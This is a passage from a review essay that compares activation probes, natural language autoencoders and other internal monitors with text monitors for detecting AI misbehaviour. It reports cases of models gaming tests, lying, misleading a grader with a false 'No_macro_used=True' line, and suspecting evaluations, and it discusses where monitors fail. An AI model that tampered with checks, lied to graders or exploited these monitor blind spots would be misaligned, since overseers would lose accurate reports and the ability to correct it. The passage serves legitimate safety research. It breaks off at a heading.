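Li and colleagues next tested facts that weren't in the input. They invented people, generated biographies and interviews about them, and fine-tuned a target model on these texts. The target learned each person's country of origin, favourite food and four other attributes, but the verbalizer wasn't trained on them. The input contained a person's name but none of these facts.

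Li and colleagues made three versions of the dataset. In the first, the attributes fitted common associations with the names, so a person with a Spanish-sounding name might come from Spain. In the second, they shuffled the attributes between people. In the third, they made up the attributes as well. LIT's accuracy on country was 72% in the first version, compared with 36% for a text-only reader. Its accuracy fell to 3% in the second version. In the third, every method scored zero on all six attributes, although they had checked that the target model had learned the facts.

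In the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than those the target had learned, so the verbalizer was apparently relying on its own associations with the names.

Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts from the third version. LIT could now answer some of the questions, with an average accuracy of 24% across the six attributes. They also paired this verbalizer with a target that had never learned the facts, so a faithful reading of its activations would not have contained them. LIT's accuracy averaged 27%. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But accuracy was about the same whether or not the target had learned the facts, which suggests that the answers came mainly from the verbalizer.

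In monitoring, the same error would be to mistake a verbalizer's own guess about cheating for the agent's intention. Li and colleagues note that their evidence comes from small models and mostly from question answering. They add that verbalizers may still provide real insights, but that researchers need controlled experiments to find out when.

### The same text in different models

Karvonen and colleagues responded to this criticism with their own experiment on invented people. They rebuilt the shuffled dataset because the original wasn't public. Their oracles had never seen the facts, so the minority of answers that the oracles got right probably came from the target's activations. They also argue that the highest achievable score is unclear, since even linear probes had reached only 25% on a related dataset. The experiment shows that a verbalizer can convey privileged information but often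 fails to.

Another way to answer the criticism is to keep the text constant and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used versions of an open model that had learned to play Taboo with different secret words. Three of these versions received the same prompt, and the verbalizer, which had trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each. Text inversion can't explain the differences, because the text was the same.

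An auditor can use the same control by running a transcript through both the suspect model and an unmodified version of it. A word such as "cheat" that appears in both readings probably comes from the text. If it appears only for the suspect model, it reflects something in that model's weights. This control requires a suitable unmodified model. A developer could use an earlier version, but it might already have the goal.

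Researchers can also subtract one set of activations from the other and interpret the difference. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models that had learned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An oracle that interpreted the differences on harmless prompts typically enabled an auditing agent to name the subject of the bad advice, but not to conclude that anything was wrong with the model. A better tool might not have revealed the problem either, since most of these models behaved normally outside that subject.

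A correct answer also means little if the tool gives the same answer for other models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often the descriptions for each secret-word model mention the other models' secret words. These false positives were rare for most words, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for Qwen models with a different secret word. The tool's apparent success on the model whose secret word was "book" was therefore weak evidence.

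### Removing or shuffling the activations

Removing the activations shows how much a tool can produce without them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* includes such a test on Qwen3, a Chinese model that has learned about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but often refuses to discuss them or lies about them. An oracle for Qwen3 described what the model was withholding. But the oracle sometimes revealed more without the activations, and an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it already had the information, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship. The published version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

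Shuffling, a similar control, pairs each question with evidence from a different transcript. Denamganaï used it to measure how well a monitor could do from the questions alone. Each question contained one true account of a conversation and eight false ones, which differed from the true account in one or two claims. A monitor's score was the share of false accounts that it ranked below the true one, so guessing should give 0.5. With shuffled evidence, a language model acting as the monitor scored 0.6, presumably because it could recognize some false accounts by their wording.

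Denamganaï therefore measures each monitor's gain over this floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.6, a score of 0.7 is a gain of 25%, because it covers a quarter of the distance from the floor to a perfect score of 1. The language model's gain was at least 92% when it read the transcript and 12% to 25% when it read NLA descriptions. The transcript was enough to answer these questions, so the result shows how much detail the descriptions lose, but whether they add anything about the model itself remains unknown.

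### When the transcript is silent

To test whether activations add information, researchers need facts about the model that the transcript doesn't settle but that they can establish another way. Denamganaï adapted the hint tests used on written reasoning, which compare answers with and without a hint to establish whether the hint changed the answer. In the adapted test, the models answered without a CoT, so they couldn't explain themselves. A monitor with the right answers may be able to guess when a hint has misled the model, so Denamganaï designed the test to prevent this. A linear probe could still detect from the activations whether the hint had mattered, while the verbal readings contained little of this information.

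*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which the words are the same but the situation differs. The experimenters gave 25 pairs of problems to Qwen3, leaving necessary information out of one problem in each pair. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning about both problems in a pair. For 53 of these phrases, the oracle gave the same answer in both contexts. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

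This could mean that the oracle wasn't using the activations, or that the activations for those phrases didn't contain the difference. A probe trained on the same activations could help distinguish these explanations. If the probe found the difference, the problem would be with the oracle.

Another test in the same study had a positive result. The experimenters steered the model towards talking like a pirate, but so weakly that its text hardly changed. A language model reading the text did not detect the steering, but the oracle did.

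A monitor may also have learned to recognize the test scenarios instead of the property it is supposed to detect. A probe trained on examples of altered tests might respond to anything about testing software. Experimenters can check this by testing both monitors on other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting logs or deliberately underperforming. Training a model organism on one narrow behaviour can also leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues mixed a large amount of ordinary chat into the training data to reduce this effect, but they accept that real training changes a model in many more ways.

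All of these tests depend on knowing the truth about the model organism. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie or conceal something, and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a model sincerely believes its false statements, a lie detector is right not to flag them, but the experimenters would count this as a failure. Anthropic describes one way to check what a model believes. The experimenters first ask a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure, for example with a role-play or a threat. If the model's answer changes to a false one, they ask "Are you sure?" to see whether the model sticks to it.

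### Asking the model instead

A developer can also ask the model what it did. This takes much less work than training a verbalizer, so any internal monitor should at least do better than a follow-up question. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a study by Anthropic researchers, found that models could often identify their own lies when asked about them separately, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. Even models trained to lie could identify their lies this way.

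Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an NLA to a follow-up question when checking, for example, whether a model believes it is being tested. First, a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and draw new conclusions, so it might recognize a test only when the question suggests one. An NLA reads a single activation from the time of the decision, so it probably has less opportunity to infer anything new. Second, the model may lie in its answer. Training rewards an NLA for describing the activation fully, so its description might be honest even if the original model's answer would not be.

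The concern about new conclusions matters more for passing beliefs than for goals, because a model with a lasting goal should still have it when the developer asks. The case for using an internal monitor to find goals therefore depends mostly on whether models are dishonest about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may be honest, and testing this would require models that have a known goal and deny it when asked.

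### From a reading to a cause

An internal monitor can be useful even if the pattern it detects doesn't cause the behaviour. But a claim that a goal is driving the model's choices requires causal evidence. For example, in the J-lens experiments, "Spanish" appeared in the readings while the model continued a Spanish passage, but changing it to "French" didn't affect the text.

Steering experiments also need a control, because any large change to the activations could disrupt the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference. They also steered it with a random vector as a control. The model gave odd numbers more often with the edit than with the random vector, and every answer was still a number, so the effect is unlikely to be just damage to the model.

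### A checklist for the evidence

Strong evidence that an internal monitor adds something useful would allow a yes to each of these questions:

- Does adding the internal monitor catch more than the text monitor alone at the same overall false-positive rate?
- Did the text monitor have the full transcript, and as much training and computing power as the internal monitor?
- Does the reading change when an unmodified model processes the same text?
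- Does the advantage disappear without the activations, or with activations from another transcript?
- Does the monitor still work on kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training?
- Does it work when the written reasoning is silent and the experimenters have another way to establish the truth?
- Does it do better than asking the model a follow-up question?
- If the claim is about what drives the model, does steering the detected pattern change its behaviour more than steering with a random vector does?

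## Do probes on activations catch what text monitors miss?

A linear probe scores one chosen property instead of producing a description, so its error rate is easy to measure. Researchers have compared probes with text monitors on several kinds of misbehaviour.

### From activations to a verdict

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

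p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w holds the weights and b is a constant. For example, if the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and b is 0.5, the total is 1 and p is 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until examples labelled as bad score high and harmless ones score low. A simpler method, difference in means, sets w to the average activation of the bad examples minus the average of the harmless ones.

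Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations they use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

The labels for training probes usually come from another language model that reads text. Cunningham and colleagues used a text classifier's judgments to train a probe for dangerous weapons information. A probe trained this way can still be useful, because it takes much less compute to run than the labeller and because the labeller often has evidence, such as the finished answer, that a monitor won't have in time.

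How well a detector spots attempted cheating depends heavily on how its training examples are labeled. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that could cheat by editing its tests. They trained some detectors to recognize any attempt to cheat, and others to recognize only successful cheating. On problems with editable tests, the activation-based detectors trained on attempts scored at least 0.96 at spotting attempts, where guessing would give 0.5. Those trained on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65, and most of them ranked failed attempts as safer than honest work.

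A 400-token reply produces 400 scores, which a monitor has to combine into one decision. A single stray token can inflate the maximum, while the average can hide a short burst of misbehaviour. Jiang and colleagues average the eight highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, and flag the exchange as soon as a running average crosses a threshold.

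They also had to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. If a harmful reply and a harmless one begin with the same sentence, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on that sentence, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Their training therefore gives each token's error a weight that grows with the smoothed score z:

weight of token t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

The sum runs over all the tokens, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe then receives almost no penalty for scoring the shared opening as harmless, but is heavily penalized for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply.

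Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If n independent checks each raise a false alarm with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). At 5% per check, ten checks flag about 40% of harmless tasks.

### Features that need no labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations alone. It computes a long list of features f and rebuilds the activation from them:

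f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

h ≈ W₂f + b₂

Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations while keeping most features at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature after what they find, such as "falsified test results". An auditor can search these features for something nobody thought to label in advance.

An automatic monitor still needs a rule for which features should raise an alarm. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a linear classifier on their SAE features, a step that required labels. They averaged the classifier's probabilities over all tokens and several layers, and flagged a reply if the average reached 0.5.

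A probe is narrower than a verbal reading because it detects only the property it was trained on, or whatever happened to accompany that property in its training examples. If the coding agent changes a test's expected answer, a deception probe may return 0.9, but the score doesn't indicate whom the agent is deceiving or why. If the agent is copying itself to another server, the same probe may return nothing unusual.

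### Predicting an unsafe answer

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tests whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning that its answer will be unsafe. The researchers gave harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, to five open reasoning models. Earlier training on long worked solutions had made these models less likely to refuse. The researchers cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. An automatic evaluator then labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

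The probe's input was the last-layer activation at the end of a sentence. The researchers compared the probe with monitors that read the text. These included seven computer science graduate students, large language models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, existing classifiers for harmful content, and ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same labels.

The table gives F1 scores for CoTs of 500 tokens. F1 is high only if a monitor finds most of the safe answers and is usually right when it predicts one. On StrongReject with s1.1-7B, guessing would score 27.

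| Model | Benchmark | Probe | ModernBERT | Best other text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | StrongReject | 69 | 44 | 52 |
| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 71 | 32 | 52 |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 74 | 65 | 59 |
| s1.1-14B | StrongReject | 55 | 30 | 47 |
| s1.1-32B | StrongReject | 75 | 42 | 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongReject | 56 | 26 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongReject | 58 | 44 | 52 |

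The students took a smaller test of 60 examples. A probe trained on only 100 examples beat every student, as well as GPT-4.1 with the same 100 examples in its prompt. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Interviews afterwards revealed that they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the CoT.

The chains of thought misled readers because they contained signs of both compliance and refusal. In one case, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the instructions anyway. Others discussed harmful material and ended in a refusal. The harmful-content classifiers had learned to judge whether a text is harmful, not to predict what the model will do next.

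The probe could also predict answers early. For s1.1-7B, its F1 score was about 50 before the model had written any reasoning, and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. Much of the signal was therefore available from how the model had processed the request. Such an early warning is useful, but it isn't evidence that the probe had detected hidden reasoning.

This comparison partly equalises training. ModernBERT was trained on the same labels as the probe, but it is a small model, and nobody fine-tuned a large one. The result also depends on the metric. When Chan and colleagues measured performance across all thresholds, one of the harmful-content classifiers did better than the probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B (61 against 54) and about as well on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Part of the probe's lead on those models may therefore come from a better-placed threshold. The study covers only refusals,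 so it doesn't show whether the probe would work on other kinds of misbehaviour.

### A signal for cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example by altering a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) looked for it in Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three common benchmarks for agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in probes doing well.

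The researchers found the direction by difference in means, using simple synthetic code examples. To check what it represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design processors to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a machine learning system that cheated at redrawing maps by hiding information in an almost imperceptible signal. Neither passage resembles the training examples on the surface, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a measure, not just a quirk of the code.

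The same check showed that the direction also becomes active when a model only reads about cheating, so a monitor based on it could raise a false alarm when an agent reviews someone else's dishonest code.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and that probes trained on short synthetic examples also worked well on long agent tasks. That is a demanding test, and passing it counts in the probes' favour. But at least half the runs on these benchmarks involved cheating, so a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. Catches therefore mean little unless the monitor also avoids flagging honest runs. The definition of cheating is also broad, and includes copying a remembered solution when told to work the problem out, which is much less worrying than tampering with the grader.

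Goodfire also argues for probes because having a second language model read every transcript is slow and expensive. This argument holds even if a probe catches nothing that a good text monitor would miss.

### When the text monitor gets the same labels

Jiang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how much equal training matters. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, with prompts that permitted cheating. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts, using the final files and hidden test results. The researchers then measured how well each monitor separated cheating from honest work on the same problem.

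A probe on the activations scored 0.987, while a language model prompted to judge the text scored 0.785. A simple classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, using 22 features of the final code and tests, scored 0.985, so nearly all of the probe's advantage came from training rather than from information missing from the text. The labelling model had seen some of those features, which may have helped the simple classifier.

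Combining activations with the file features raised the score to 0.997. File features did slightly better when the agent could edit its tests, where cheating leaves obvious marks, while activations did better when the tests were read-only and the agent could cheat only inside its solution.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. In hacking-related sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers work for Reflection AI, which built both the probe and the model it monitors.

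Tests with hints come closer to the case in which the written reasoning omits what influenced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint and kept only the answers whose CoT never mentioned the hint. When a model chose the hinted option, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have chosen differently without the hint. A nonlinear probe on activations at the end of the CoT did better than GPT-5-nano reading the whole transcript. A probe on activations from before the CoT began did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

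In one of these models, a probe could also identify which option the hint had favoured. Its accuracy was 99% at the start of the CoT, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, so a monitor that sampled only the middle would have found almost nothing.

GPT-5-nano had instructions but no training on the labels. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) controls for the difference in training by fine-tuning a text monitor on the same labels as the probe. On mathematics problems with a written CoT, the text monitor scored 0.92 and the probe 0.91. On commonsense questions, the probe scored about 0.81 and the text monitor about 0.68.

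Ferreira and colleagues traced the difference to contradictions in the text. When a hint determined the answer to a mathematics problem, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. A trained reader can learn to look for this contradiction. On commonsense questions, a model can give plausible reasons for almost any answer, so the text contains fewer signs that it followed a hint. The experiment used one model with a billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to follow hints. The results still suggest that probes add most where a false justification is easy to write. Explanations of motives are probably easier to invent than arithmetic.

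### Using both monitors together

Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a text classifier trained on the same kind of data, then tested this combination on about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous weapons information from Claude. With each system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the combination let fewer attacks through than either monitor alone or two text classifiers combined. The probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, which suggests that the probe was using different evidence.

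The researchers chose the mixing weights using the test data, which usually makes results look better than they are. Here it probably made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well. The experiment is the best evidence so far that activations and text complement each other, but it studied users trying to misuse a model, not a model with goals of its own.

Gao found more mixed results on three tasks. The text monitoring used forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter language model, combined with word statistics on two of the tasks. Gao set each monitor's threshold on separate data, aiming to keep false alarms below 5%.

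| What the monitor had to predict | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message involves high stakes | 38% caught | 50% | 64% |
| The model will refuse | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| An agent will obey instructions planted in its data | 2 of 38 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |

Adding activations helped on the first two tasks, though the first used a weak text monitor based only on word statistics. It didn't help on the third task, which is closest to monitoring an agent. Another probe for that task had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 bad cases under a strict limit on false alarms. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but under a strict limit the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless cases. If a few of those outscore nearly all the bad cases, the threshold must be set above them, and the monitor misses nearly all the bad cases. Each case also consisted of ten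 attempts, which gave the harmless cases more chances to produce a high score.

The thresholds didn't always hold on new data. On the agent task, those meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. To set a threshold and be 95% confident that the false alarm rate will stay below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. Thirty-eight bad cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit from combining the monitors, but a high AUROC is clearly not enough to justify using a probe as an alarm.

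### Misbehaviour the probe hasn't seen

Probes often do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour. When Jiang and colleagues left one kind of cheating out of the training data, their probes still detected cheating inside the solution with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.76 to 0.82 on tampering with tests. On a different set of programming problems, one version of the probe scored 0.917, while the version that had looked best on the original data scored 0.634. A developer couldn't have known in advance which to choose.

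Developers mostly want to catch lies that a model tells without being instructed to, but a probe can score well overall and still miss most of them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie probe scored 0.94 overall on a small Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one. These scores covered both lies the researchers had instructed the model to tell and lies it told spontaneously. At the threshold in use, the probe flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies on the small model and 2% on the larger one. The paper notes that these lies were subtle, so the probe may not be broken.

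*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that activation detectors got much worse on models whose beliefs researchers had verified, while a language model judge that read the chain of thought remained strong. It also cites a benchmark of more than 70,000 lies and honest answers on which this kind of judge did best overall. The judge failed on one set of lies, in which the model hid what it knew about hazardous subjects, because nothing in the transcript showed that knowledge. Only a probe trained on the benchmark detected those lies. The activations therefore contained information that the text lacked, but finding it took labelled examples of the same kind of lie.

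Some evidence suggests that detection gets easier as models improve. *Did you lie?* compared four detectors, including two activation probes and a text-based judge, on models of different sizes. One probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it lied in its last message. All four detectors did better on more capable models. Since the text-based judge improved too, this trend alone doesn't show that probes have an advantage.

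### From a flagged act to a goal

Most of these studies trained probes on labels for single acts, such as an unsafe answer or a gamed test. These acts don't establish that a model has a misaligned goal, because they could also result from a weak tendency to refuse or a prompt that permitted cheating.

Wilhelm and colleagues came closer to measuring a lasting tendency, because they labeled each activation by the version of the model that produced it. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, and gave both the same prompts. A classifier trained on the activations learned to tell the two versions apart. They then tested it on versions that weren't used to train it, whose own training data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking, and its scores generally rose with that percentage.

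This pattern must come from a difference in the weights, but not necessarily from a difference in aims. The two sets of training examples also differed in subject and style, and the classifier may have detected those differences instead. Wilhelm and colleagues checked their probe against GPT-4o's judgments of the written answers. The two agreed fairly well, but this comparison treats a text monitor's judgments as correct, so it can't show that the probe caught anything the text monitor missed.

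To train a probe for a goal, researchers would need examples of models pursuing that goal in many unrelated tasks, and of harmless models acting similarly for other reasons. They can produce such examples with model organisms, but would first have to decide which goal to train into them. The probe might then recognize that goal elsewhere, but would be unlikely to reveal one that nobody had thought of.

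## Do verbal readings reveal thoughts missing from the written reasoning?

Unlike a probe's score, a verbal reading can contain a thought that nobody was looking for. It can also contain thoughts the model never had, so researchers need ways to check readings against other evidence.

The most careful work on this question concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers predict how a model will behave in real use partly by putting it in staged situations, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence about how it would behave otherwise. Developers mostly learn about such suspicions when the model writes them down, so they could miss unwritten ones.

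In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences, to the same response. One description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Because nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers turned such descriptions into a measure and checked whether it rose and fell when it should.

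### Fifty tokens per transcript

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding its calls to software tools. The NLA described the activation at each token, and a language model graded whether the description referred to a test. They counted the model as aware of a test in that transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to one. A separate grader judged whether the model had mentioned a test in its text.

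Descriptions of a test were hard to separate from descriptions of a task's format. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, because SWE-bench is a set of coding problems for testing models, but didn't count "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The distinction is debatable, since a model might recognize a familiar kind of problem without considering that someone is testing it.

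An accuracy of 97% would be too low if the errors were mostly false alarms. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of them would flag about 78% of harmless transcripts. In the controls, the actual grader flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a rough noise level. Their measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic reports values of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% on real conversations with Claude.

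With only 50 control transcripts, 2 of them flagged, the true noise rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A flag rate just above 5% on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of awareness, but the 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is hard to explain as noise.

### Changing what the model should believe

The first of three checks compared tests with real use. An obvious weakness is that tests and real conversations also differ in subject and style, so a verbalizer might recognize a typical test scenario from the gist of an activation even if the original model had not.

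The second check kept the tasks the same and changed the activations. The researchers made a steering vector from the difference between activations on a prompt with a statement that the model was being tested and activations on a matched prompt without it. Adding the vector raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six evaluations they tried, including two sets of exam questions on which the model never wrote about being tested.

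This makes it less likely that the verbalizer was only guessing from the task. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may just have detected the added vector. The experiment shows that the NLA responds to this direction in the activations, but not how strongly the model would have represented a test without steering.

For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a formal multiple-choice question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA measure was lower or unchanged on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

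Rewriting a prompt also removes formatting that a verbalizer might mention regardless of what the model believes, so none of the three checks is decisive. Šekrst and Geld reasonably conclude from the manipulations that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. For a developer, whether this state changes the model's behavior matters more than whether it counts as a belief.

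### Why 26% isn't a probability

The measure can show that one evaluation looks more artificial to the model than another, or that a rewritten prompt helped. It can't give the probability that the model believes it is in a test, partly because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. If mentions of a test were spread evenly across descriptions, a transcript rate of 26% could arise with only about 0.6% of descriptions mentioning one. Sampling 200 tokens per transcript would then have raised the rate to about 70%.

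In the blackmail test, however, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the model stated its suspicion in only a small part of them. If a thought occupies 1% of a response, 50 random tokens have only about a 40% chance of including any of it.

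But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the descriptions didn't mention a test, so sampling can't explain the omission. Since the NLA can miss a thought that the model is putting into words, a lack of suspicion in its descriptions is poor evidence that the model suspects nothing.

These tools normally seem to miss most of the relevant positions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested twelve Taboo-playing models, and the descriptions contained the secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions. Sampling fifty random tokens would almost certainly reveal a thought this widespread, so sampling works much better for a lasting preoccupation than for a brief one.

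### The same checks with the Jacobian lens

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists words that an activation disposes the model to say. The score at a position is

score = average lens log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average lens log-probability of 100 unrelated words

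averaged over the layers where the lens gives readable results. The unrelated words are ordinary nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". Subtracting their average means that a position scores high only if the two test-related words stand out.

The researchers first compared this score with the NLA's judgements at about 94,000 positions, each at the start of a model turn in an audit. The NLA had flagged 198 of these positions, and the J-lens score separated them from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

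That is substantial agreement for a score based on two words, but the score would make a poor alarm because the NLA flagged so few positions. A threshold that 5% of the unflagged positions exceeded would return about 4,700 of them, along with at most 198 flagged ones. The word "fictional" can also become active when a conversation is about a novel.

The J-lens score passed the same three checks. It rose and fell with steering on all six evaluations tested. More realistic prompts lowered its average on all eleven evaluations tested, and eight of the drops were statistically significant. Twelve of the sixteen evaluations scored above ordinary Claude Code sessions, and ten scored above ordinary chats.

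The blackmail test was among the highest-scoring evaluations, which suggests that the activations contained the suspicion and the NLA measure missed it. Both tools read the same model's activations, so their agreement doesn't establish what the model believed. However, they work differently enough that they are unlikely to share every error.

### Evaluation awareness in other models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) applies a verbalizer to a larger set of simulated audits. The auditors first removed scenarios in which the model was told it was being evaluated. They then read the activation at the start of each of the model's turns, rather than at random tokens, because models often store information about the coming response there.

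Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unverbalized. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the verbalizer's readings showed awareness in only seven. The auditors caution that false alarms might be more common in higher-stakes real conversations, which would resemble the audits more closely.

A probe for evaluation awareness correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, so at least one of the two must often have been wrong. The auditors trusted transcripts more when both methods flagged them. In one of these, the model played a shopping assistant instructed to promote sponsors' products without telling users. Its replies never mentioned a test, but one of the verbalizer's descriptions read "Meta-evaluation context about advertising integrity".

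Suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model made it cooperate somewhat more with harmful instructions and attempts at misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to affect behaviour, but not enough to suggest that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

Other models also represent the difference between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to distinguish real user requests from test questions, and all six probes scored above 0.7 at their best layer. The test questions came from a mathematics benchmark and a truthfulness benchmark, so the probes may partly have learned to recognize those subjects.

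Models that represented the difference better also tended to write more often about being evaluated. Anthropic's newer models may be following this pattern, since the Claude Sonnet 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026) reports significantly more written evaluation awareness than in earlier models. An internal reading adds less when a model writes down its suspicions more often.

### A false label for a grader

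Models in training may also think about whoever is grading their work. In one transcript found during the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used a macro anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions referred to a presumed grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it. Nothing in the model's text mentioned a grader. A text monitor could have caught the violation without the NLA by comparing the false statement with the rest of the script. The NLA's descriptions added a possible reason for the false statement. The line could have been a mistake, for instance if the model wrote it before deciding to use a macro, but the descriptions make that less likely.

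To study this kind of reasoning, the researchers used the odd-number task. A line of code in the task rewards even answers, and Opus 4.6 usually gives one. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model was representing the reward for even numbers, the possibility of an alignment test, and both odd and even answers as options.

Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the researchers steered at only one token, the bracket that closes the reward code. This is evidence that the model was using information about the reward, which the descriptions alone could not establish.

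The behaviour is brittle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note in an appendix that changing the size of the reward, or even small numerical details of how the model runs, can greatly alter how often it gives even numbers. The example is also weak evidence that verbal readings can reveal hidden reasons, because anyone who read the instructions could guess why the model answered 42.

The J-lens did worse than the NLA on this transcript. Gurnee and colleagues had an automated investigator assess claims about what the model was thinking, and it scored 4.5 out of 10 using J-lens words and 10 out of 10 using NLA descriptions. The J-lens returned words such as "reward" and "contestant", which weren't specific enough to establish that the model suspected it was being evaluated. However, the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, which gave the NLA a large advantage.

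### Grader awareness across a training run

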